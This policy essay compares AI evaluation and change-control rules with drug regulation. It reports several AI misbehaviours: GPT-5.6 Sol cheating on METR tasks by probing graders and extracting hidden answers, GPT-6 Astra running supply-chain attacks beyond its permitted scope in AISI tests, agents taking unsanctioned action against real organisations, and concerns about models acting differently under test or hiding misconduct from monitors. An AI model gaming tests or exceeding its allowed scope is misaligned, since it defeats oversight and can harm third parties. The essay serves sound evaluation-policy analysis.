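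The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" had been served the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

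This is OpenAI's own account, and the episode did not involve the catastrophic risks that dangerous-capability evaluations test for. Results from GPT-4o's original biological and cyber tests may well have remained valid. But any rule that treats large changes differently from small ones depends on someone predicting how large a change will be. OpenAI had expected this one to be "fairly subtle" and had not proactively announced it.

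### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same day in September 2026.

The difference came from the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It carries over the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

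| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness. TNW added that many reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness.

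OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

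Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions and the adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its products use, which is sensible, though the company has an obvious interest in the higher score.

In dangerous-capability evaluations, by contrast, a developer that wants to release a model benefits if the model does badly at designing a pathogen or breaking into a network, so a generic harness that loses track of earlier work would suit the developer. The European Commission's Code tries to prevent this by requiring testers to match the harness and tools the developer expects people to use, and the skill of the attackers the developer is worried about. ARC-AGI-3 measures puzzle-solving, so a harness may matter more or less in a biological or cyber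 test. Still, a capability score in a dossier is hard to interpret without a description of the harness, and a better harness can make the score out of date even if the weights don't change.

### How medicine handles change

Drug companies change their products too. They move factories, replace equipment and reformulate tablets for decades after approval, and the FDA does not ask for new clinical trials each time. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as far as these affect safety or effectiveness:

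- For a major change, such as a new formulation or a manufacturing step that may alter the impurities, the company must wait for the FDA's approval.
- For a moderate change, the company files the details and can usually start selling the changed product 30 days later, unless the FDA objects that the change is really a major one or that information is missing. It can make some changes as soon as the FDA receives the filing, including many stronger safety warnings.
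- For a minor change, such as removing an ingredient that only affects the drug's colour, the company reports it in its next annual report.

A drug company must assess the effects of any manufacturing change before it distributes the product made with that change. It can also ask the FDA to approve a test protocol in advance for a particular type of change. If the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may need less review.

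An AI regulator could copy this structure. It might require approval for new tools and weaker safeguards, 30 days' notice for routine retraining, and an annual list of corrections to the user interface. The difficulty is deciding which category a change belongs in. Chemists know from long experience which manufacturing steps affect a drug's impurities, whereas OpenAI misjudged the effect of an update to a model it had already updated several times.

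Rules for medical devices that contain AI deal more directly with products that change. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future changes in its original application, along with the methods for developing and testing them and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can also cover software that updates itself. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

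Suppose a device looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The manufacturer could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, specifying the test images and the accuracy each new version must reach. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable. The manufacturer needs a new submission for any version that misses the accuracy target or any change that isn't in the plan.

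Such a plan could work for some parts of a frontier model. A developer might agree in advance how it will retrain a filter and how many dangerous requests the new filter must catch. A plan for general post-training would be much harder to write, because a frontier model has no single use on which to measure accuracy, and the developer may not know which behaviours the training will affect. The EU's Model Report must include a high-level description of how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, but this forecast has no pass mark and no agreement from the AI Office.

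Generic drugs are the most ambitious precedent, because a different company makes the product and doesn't have to repeat the original trials of safety and effectiveness. The company must instead show bioequivalence, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines as the absence of a significant difference in the rate and extent to which the active ingredient becomes available where it acts in the body. Researchers typically give both products to a few dozen healthy volunteers at different times and measure the drug in their blood to compare total exposure and peak concentration. For each measure, the FDA ordinarily requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages to fall between 80% and 125%.

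Such a small study can stand in for large trials because most swallowed drugs act through the bloodstream. If the same ingredient reaches the blood at the same speed and in the same amount, it should have the same effects on the heart, the liver and the disease, even though nobody has measured those effects again.

### The EU's test for a similar model

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The European Commission's examples include material changes in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what it has access to, whether through further post-training, additional tools or more computing time. New uses, serious incidents, the passage of time and better test methods can also require an update.

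If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model. This is stricter than a duty to report afterwards, and it covers most of the parts that can change without a change of name. However, the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. The AI Office gets the updated report within five business days of the developer's internal sign-off, with the same possible extension as for a first report, so users may have the changed model before officials have read about it. If the Code had applied in April 2025, an update that OpenAI considered subtle might not have led to a new report.

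Appendix 2 of the Code contains the nearest equivalent to approval of a generic drug. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, although the developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer must have no good reason, such as a known difference between the models, to expect a material increase in risk. A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need external evaluators for that risk, and if it qualifies for every risk, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

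The light benchmarks therefore serve the same purpose as the blood test, but they are much weaker evidence. A language model has no single quantity that corresponds to a drug's concentration in the blood, so equal scores on the tested tasks are a poor guide to behaviour on others. The April version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's tests but behaved differently with users.

The result can also depend on the harness. In the Provider Adapter, Astra's six effort settings all scored within about three points, so they looked almost equivalent. In the Standard harness, the same settings ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A benchmark can no longer detect that one version is more capable once every version scores close to 100%.

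Drug regulators also control what generic companies compare their products with and which studies they disclose. A generic company compares its product with an FDA-approved drug. Under the Code, a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Generic companies once submitted only the studies in which their product passed, but FDA's *Requirements for Submission of Bioequivalence Data; Final Rule* (2009) requires them to submit every bioequivalence study of the formulation they want approved. Appendix 2 requires the developer to account for measurement error and leave a wide safety margin, but it has no similar rule about disclosing failed comparisons.

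A better equivalence test for models would use tasks hard enough to tell the versions apart, run in both a standard harness and the strongest one available, with the acceptable difference set beforehand. The developer would hand over every run. A pass would show that the new version was no more dangerous on those tasks, which is useful but narrower than what a blood test shows about a generic.

### Five changes in six months

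Imagine a model called Alder, which a developer releases in January with a full dossier. Between February and June the developer makes one change a month and keeps the name. The middle column below applies the drug rules by analogy, since the FDA has no category for changes such as adding web browsing.

| Change | New filing under drug-style rules? | Model Report update under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
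| February: new safety training | Yes, with approval before release | Only if behaviour changes in a way that undermines the risk case |
| March: longer context | Yes, with approval before release | Yes, if it materially increases capability |
| April: browsing tool | Yes, probably a new application | Yes, unless the January assessment covered browsing |
| May: doubled computing budget | Yes, unless the original approval allowed for it | Yes, if it materially increases capability |
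| June: weakened filter | Yes, with approval before release | Yes, if the risk case relied on the filter |

The safety training in February is meant to make Alder refuse more requests for help with pathogens. Drug companies can often strengthen a warning at once, but a warning doesn't alter the drug. This training alters the weights, so it is more like a new method of synthesis, which needs approval if it may affect the drug's properties. Under the Code, training that only reduces risk doesn't weaken the developer's case, so the developer may not need to update the report. But the developer would have to run tests to know that the training had no other effect.

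Alder's longer context lets it read an entire software project at once instead of a few files. The closest drug equivalent is a new strength of the same medicine, which a company can add to an existing approval but cannot sell until the FDA agrees. Under the Code, the requirements depend on what the longer context lets Alder do. If Alder now finds security flaws it used to miss, the developer must redo the cyber assessment before release.

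Browsing gives Alder a new way to act on the world, much as an injection gives a drug a new way into the body. For some types of application, the eCFR rule treats a drug with a new route of administration as a different drug, so the company cannot add it to the existing approval. The Code specifically mentions additional tools, but it also requires the original tests to reflect planned uses and doesn't make developers repeat work that is still valid. If the developer planned the tool in January and tested Alder with it, the developer may not need to file anything new in April.

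Doubling the computing budget resembles doubling the dose. A drug company would need approval to raise the dose above what the label allows. The Code also specifically mentions computing time, but the effect of extra time can depend on the harness. Raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum added 24 points in the Standard harness and almost nothing in the adapter.

In June, biologists complain that the filter blocks legitimate questions, so the developer loosens it. The weights stay the same and Alder is no more capable, yet this could be the most dangerous of the five changes. In drug terms, the developer has relaxed a specification, which normally needs approval. Under the Code, if the developer had relied on the filter to argue that the biological risk was acceptable, it must update the report before loosening the filter.

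The drug-style rules would be slow. The FDA usually aims to review a major manufacturing change within about four months, and at that speed most of Alder's changes would still be waiting for a decision at the end of June. The Code lets the developer move much faster, but how it treats most changes depends on what the developer considers material.

Small changes can also add up. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one and dismisses a rise of two points as negligible, five such rises add ten points without prompting an update. Makers of generic drugs avoid this drift by comparing their products with the original drug instead of with another generic. Measure 7.6 supports a similar approach, because it depends on whether the developer's original case still holds. In June, the developer should test Alder with the new training, the longer context, browsing, the larger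 computing budget and the looser filter all in place, and compare the results with those in the January dossier.

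## Who runs the tests and who checks them

Alder's developer would run all of those comparisons itself. Drug companies run their own trials too, though people often describe self-testing as the main difference between AI and medicine. Eisai designed and paid for the main lecanemab trial, and the FDA hardly ever conducts a trial of a company's product. The difference is that outsiders can check a drug trial before it starts, while it is running and after it ends.

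### The checks around a drug trial

A company must notify the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and it must enter most trials after Phase I in a public registry within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. If it runs four trials and only one goes well, it can't quietly report just that one, because the other three are also on record and the FDA can ask about them.

Before the trial, the company also writes a protocol, which sets out who can take part, what dose they will get, how many patients the trial needs and which outcome the company will use to judge whether the drug works. A statistical analysis plan adds details such as how to count patients who drop out, and the statisticians finish it before they find out who received the drug. These documents make it hard for the company to choose its main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a drug has no effect and its maker measures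 20 unrelated outcomes. Each has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

In 2000 a medical journal published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which the painkiller Celebrex appeared to cause fewer ulcer problems than two older drugs. The article covered only the first six months, though the protocol had planned for longer. FDA reviewers, who had the complete data, found no significant advantage on the main outcome, serious ulcer complications.

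A plan doesn't stop people from inventing data, so the FDA sends inspectors to some of the hospitals and clinics in a trial to compare the company's file with patients' original medical records. In a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek with about 24,000 patients, inspectors found signs of fraud when they visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400. She later went to prison. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004 without relying on that trial, but it had let its advisory committee vote without telling members about the problem.

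Reanalysis can catch mistakes and choices that favor the company, even when the records are genuine. If patients who felt worse left the trial early, for example, the drug may look better than it is. With data on every patient, FDA statisticians can see how much the result depends on the company's assumptions about the people who left.

A trial can pass all of these checks and still be a poor one. A company might compare its drug with a weak alternative, write that into the protocol and follow it faithfully.

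### How developers test their own models

AI developers make similar decisions about their evaluations, usually without having to tell anyone in advance. The first is which tests to run. A biological evaluation could be a set of multiple-choice questions about viruses, or an experiment in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model. A model could do well on the questions and still be little help to the novices, so the choice of test can decide the result.

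The developer then decides how much effort to put into eliciting the model's abilities. A few simple prompts may miss abilities that appear when the model has better tools, further training or more time to work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable AI agents appear, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

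Checking whether a model recovered a password is simple, but grading its plan for an experiment takes more judgement. Developers often have another AI model do this grading, and someone then has to find its mistakes.

Finally, the developer decides when to stop testing. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, the probability that it fails every time is 51% (0.8^3) over three attempts and about 1% over 20. A developer that stops after three failures could therefore truthfully report that the model never succeeded. In large drug trials, an independent committee reviews the interim results and applies stopping rules written beforehand. AISI has released a tool that keeps testing a model where the results are uncertain and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. A rule like this would help, provided the developer commits to it before seeing any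 results.

Developers sometimes make choices that don't flatter their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level on OpenAI's own scale, which obliged the company to add safeguards. But an outsider who sees only the final scores can't tell a careful evaluation from a half-hearted one.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

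When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got three very different estimates of the model's time horizon from the same set of runs. The time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

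Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness, so it had to decide what to do with the runs in which Sol cheated.

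| How METR counts a cheating run | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The scoring rule has such a large effect because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge a model like Sol, and excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of those tasks.

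Each rule is defensible. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, which is why METR normally counts cheating as failure. But finding and exploiting a hidden flaw takes skill, so someone worried about cyber attacks might well count it as success. Leaving the runs out treats them as missing data.

Drug trials have the same problem when a patient in pain takes a painkiller that isn't part of the trial. The statistician can count that patient as a failure, use the patient's pain score anyway, or leave the patient out. Regulators expect the company to choose before it sees the results, because otherwise it could try all three and keep the one that makes the drug look best.

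METR's usual rule gives 11.3 hours. METR had this rule before it tested Sol, so readers can see that it didn't pick the rule to produce a particular result. METR also published the other two figures and considered none of the three robust. It thought Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

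A developer that ran the same test without a scoring rule could choose whichever figure it liked without reporting anything false. It could give a regulator the reassuring figure of 11.3 hours, which according to Transformer put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. It could also impress customers with the figure of more than 270 hours, although that is well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so an analysis plan would have to fix the wording as well as the scoring.

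A plan written in advance may not anticipate what a new model will do. METR had a rule for cheating but still ended up without a figure it trusted. Drug companies face a milder version of this problem and handle it by exploring first and confirming later. A Phase II trial can look at several doses and outcomes, and the Phase III protocol then commits the company to one main question. An AI developer could likewise let its testers experiment freely, then write a fixed plan for the evaluation that decides whether the model is safe to release.

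A more serious problem is that the developer can test in private, so it could run an evaluation overnight and see the score before filing the plan it was supposed to file in advance. A regulator could make such trial runs much less useful by keeping some of the tasks secret until the developer has filed the plan.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to report a fair amount of detail about their evaluations, but mostly after running them. The European Commission requires the Model Report to contain all results relevant to understanding the model's risks. The developer must explain what the tasks were, how it elicited and scored the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare across versions and settings and, where possible, with human performance.

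Evaluations under the Code must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the results should be accurate for the test setting, indicate how the model behaves outside it, and come out much the same when someone repeats the work. The Code's glossary lists ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating tests under different conditions and hiding from human graders which model wrote an answer. These are only examples, so a developer can pick the ones it prefers.

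The Code requires developers to use elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art" and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. It mentions adjusting computing time and tools, further training and better prompts as ways to do this. It also gives testing teams a right to engineering support, partly so they can fix software bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

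Unlike the FDA, which ordinarily receives the full record of a drug's main trials, the AI Office doesn't automatically receive the full record of each evaluation. The developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. For an AI agent, a sample may be a transcript of everything the model did during a task, which is the closest equivalent to a patient's medical record.

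Five transcripts are enough to show what an evaluation looked like, but they could easily contain no sign of a problem. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model AISI tested in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 12.6% of tests. If the AI Office received five random transcripts from such an evaluation, the chance that none included an attempt to cheat would be 0.874^5, or about 51%. The office would need 23 transcripts to bring that chance below 5%, and every transcript to rescore the whole evaluation, as METR did for Sol.

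The European Commission allows the AI Office to ask for a large enough number of additional samples, and developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. So the AI Office could do something similar to the FDA's reanalysis if it asked for enough material and had the staff to review it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended a staff of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

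Under the Code, the developer still decides which tests are appropriate, how to score them and when to stop. Its general safety framework must describe how it plans to assess risks, but the developer doesn't have to file an analysis plan or notify the AI Office before running a particular evaluation. A developer that dislikes one test's result can run a different test. It should report both if both are relevant, but it is the first to judge what is relevant.

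The Code also requires tests by qualified external evaluators, except for risks on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The developer can also proceed without them if it searched early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

When outside evaluators take part, the developer chooses them and explains the choice in its Model Report. The European Commission's strict definition of independence rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but an evaluator that wants to test the developer's next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. An FDA inspector has a legal right to see a drug company's trial records, even if the company disliked the last inspection.

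### What outside evaluators get to see

An external evaluation can range from a few days of typing questions to months of studying the model's internals. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. They combine the first two into three access levels.

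| Access level | What evaluators can do | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
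| AL3, white-box | Also inspect all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels correspond to what the Code calls best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. This is their reading of the Code, which doesn't specify what each standard means for access.

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability that evaluators miss. If evaluators can only use the public version, its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave them with too few runs for a reliable result. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators have more context and can repeat a surprising test.

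Developers have some good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. A version of the model without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyber attack, and someone with grey-box access may work out parts of the model's design from its output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that let evaluators study a model without copying it. Setting these up takes staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

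To test Sol, METR received the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Under the classification above, this is still black-box access, though with more information than the minimum. METR warns that further training might teach a model to hide misconduct from the developer's monitoring rather than stop misbehaving. It says ordinary tests before release can't rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

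Evaluators often have little time as well. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Extra time can change the findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first the testers thought attackers couldn't use them. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. With a shorter deadline, CAISI might have reported that the flaws were harmless.

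### Repeating a test

AI regulators could check a developer's results much more easily than the FDA can. The main lecanemab trial followed nearly 1,800 people for 18 months, and no drug agency could repeat it just to verify Eisai's results. An evaluator with access to a model can repeat most tests within days.

AISI's December 2026 results give an idea of the cost. AISI asked OpenAI's models to take over a simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, repeating all 12 attempts with the newer model would cost about $2,000.

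Building the test was much harder. AISI spent five months on the simulated network, with help from a security company. It also misconfigured a router, which gave the models an easier start than intended. AISI can correct the network and run the test again, whereas a similar design mistake in a drug trial could waste years.

Repetition is even more useful when the evaluator adds a test that the developer didn't choose. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave the model a simulated security test to see whether it would attack software outside the permitted scope. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and when the model asked for permission, it received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement.

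Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The number of runs also matters, because if AISI had tested Sol only ten times, it would have had about an even chance of seeing no attack.

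OpenAI gave a more favourable account in its system card, calling Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the evidence came from a simulation based on tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact numbers.

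| | AISI's test | OpenAI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated security test, classifiers off | Internal coding tasks |
| What the testers counted | Completed supply-chain attacks | Flags for more severe misbehaviour |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% of runs | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% of runs | 73 flags in 54,218 tasks |

Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's test and better in OpenAI's, and both results can be correct. OpenAI's simulation drew on everyday work, where serious misbehaviour was rare for both models. AISI drew on earlier incidents and created a situation where an attack was tempting. An average over ordinary coding tasks is weak evidence of how Astra behaves in a security test, and AISI's 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers will see an attack, especially with the classifiers on. Socket noted that even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra received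 more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

A regulator with only OpenAI's figures would probably have concluded that Astra was the safer model in this respect. With AISI's results too, the regulator would have had a reason to ask how the safeguards perform in the situations where Astra is most likely to go out of bounds. Checking OpenAI's arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. AISI could find it because it had the model and designed its own test.

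### The limits of government testing

AISI has no legal right to this access. OpenAI describes its agreements with both AISI and CAISI as voluntary. If a developer withdrew, AISI could still test the public version, but only after release and with the safeguards on. The EU has a stronger power to conduct its own evaluations of models.

Developers can also use far more computing power on a model than outside testers can. A single run may need little, but a thorough evaluation needs many runs, several harnesses and generous time limits. AISI said that its December results showed only the models' minimum capabilities, and Help Net Security noted that better software around the model, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve its performance. If an evaluator with limited computing power finds a dangerous ability, that is good evidence that the model has it, but if the evaluator finds nothing,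 the model may simply have needed more computing power to show it.

Evaluators also have to allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. AISI considered this possibility the main limitation of its September results.

Government testers can cause accidents too. According to OpenAI, AISI told the company on 3 August 2026 that models had gone beyond the permitted scope during a routine cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. AISI had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. By October AISI had tightened the security of its test systems, though it said some of the work was unfinished.

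## Secrecy for business reasons and secrecy for safety reasons

An outsider who wants to check a dangerous-capability evaluation needs the tasks, prompts and transcripts, some of which could also help an attacker. Drug dossiers seldom carry this risk. Eisai's manufacturing methods, for example, could help a competitor but would be of little use to a terrorist.

Drug regulators mostly protect a company's secrets as commercial information, because disclosure could damage its business. FDA rules define a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product and that took innovation or substantial effort to develop. The rules also protect the kinds of valuable business data that companies customarily keep in strict confidence. The EMA's policy on publishing clinical data treats information as commercially confidential if it isn't already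 public and disclosing it may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This covers harm to anyone, so Bostrom's list includes a company losing its intellectual property to a rival. People in AI policy usually use the term more narrowly, for information that could help someone hurt people outside the company.

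Bostrom also distinguishes several ways information can be hazardous. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous. A general idea can be enough for a skilled person, and even the news that something is possible may encourage others to try it. Drawing attention to a potent idea can add to the risk even when the idea is already public, because an attacker has many options and doesn't know which would work best. An evaluation can create all three hazards. A transcript may contain a working method, a high score shows that a model can do the task, and an attacker can learn from the list of tasks what the experts worry about most.

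### Five differences

| Question | Commercial confidentiality | Information hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed by disclosure? | The company | Anyone an attacker might target |
| Does the reason expire? | Usually, as products age and rivals catch up | Only when defences improve, which may take weeks or decades |
| Can the owner waive it? | Yes | No, because the people at risk have not agreed |
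| Can harmless parts become dangerous together? | Sometimes, if a rival can piece together a process | Often, because a collection can save an attacker the search |
| Which side does the public interest favour? | Usually disclosure | Both sides |

Commercial secrets in a drug file are protected for a limited time, and for biologics the protection of most safety and effectiveness data ends when the licence is issued. The company can also give up its protection earlier, as Eisai did with its public briefing document. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that secrecy could also be temporary for models that developers use for their own research. A developer could first tell regulators and auditors how such a model relates to its public models, then publish that information after a short delay.

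Information stays hazardous for as long as an attacker could use it. Details of a software flaw become much less dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, but a biological method may have no equivalent fix. The developer also can't waive the protection, since most of the possible victims have no connection to the developer.

EU law on access to documents treats business and security reasons for secrecy differently. An EU institution can refuse to release a document to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exception for public security has no such override. This is harder to justify for AI evaluations than for cases where the public interest lies entirely in secrecy, because withholding a dangerous result can also put people at risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard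 for chemical and biological evaluations, argues that detailed reports help governments avoid both too much caution and too little, and give defenders time to prepare.

### The regulator's own copy

A drug company loses little by showing the FDA everything, because the agency doesn't sell drugs and its staff can face prosecution for leaking trade secrets. Commercial confidentiality is therefore a reason to keep the dossier from rivals and the public, but hardly ever from the regulator. With an information hazard, however, every additional reader and stored copy, including the regulator's, creates another opportunity for theft or a leak.

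The EU's Code of Practice treats commercial secrets much as drug law does. The European Commission requires a Model Report to include the model's system prompt and a description of the developer's security measures. The report may also have to summarise new designs that make models much more capable or cheaper to run. Rivals would pay a good deal for this information, but the developer can't withhold it from the AI Office on commercial grounds. The AI Office can specify a secure channel for the report and must handle it under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

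However, the developer may redact even the AI Office's copy where national security laws that apply to the developer require it. The wording isn't limited to European laws. For example, a US agency might test an American company's model with classified questions and give the company the results. If American law forbids the company to share them, the AI Office could receive a Model Report without the results of the most worrying test. It might then have to judge the risk from the company's conclusion alone or run its own test.

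The Code also has a smaller gap for commercial secrets. Developers must attach available reports from external evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer's contract with an evaluator could therefore keep part of a test report from the AI Office, whereas a drug company can't use such a contract to withhold a study.

In the United States, the secrecy extends to the standard itself. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the June 2026 order tells officials to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Officials must use that process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the category that the voluntary review is for. A generic drug maker can check its product against the FDA's published limits before it applies, but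 an AI developer can't check its model against a benchmark it isn't allowed to see.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark tasks secret. Attackers could learn from them which weaknesses worry the government, and a developer could train its model on them, which would make the scores meaningless. But these reasons don't justify keeping the whole procedure secret. A medical board can keep its exam questions secret and still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the rules for appeals.

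The White House kept the procedure secret too. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on 9 September that more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had written a letter asking for its publication. Officials had shown the finished framework to selected technology companies in August, but had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that the secrecy strengthened the biggest companies, because everyone else had to prepare for a review without knowing its rules.

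Their argument seems strong. Commercial confidentiality can't justify hiding the government's own rules, and officials could put any dangerous details in a classified annex. The White House turned a security secret into a commercial advantage by showing the rules only to some companies. The procedure itself might reveal something sensitive, but outsiders have no way to check. The harm is limited while participation remains voluntary, but Taft expects that participation may become normal in the industry and that the classified benchmarks may influence later regulation or government purchasing rules.

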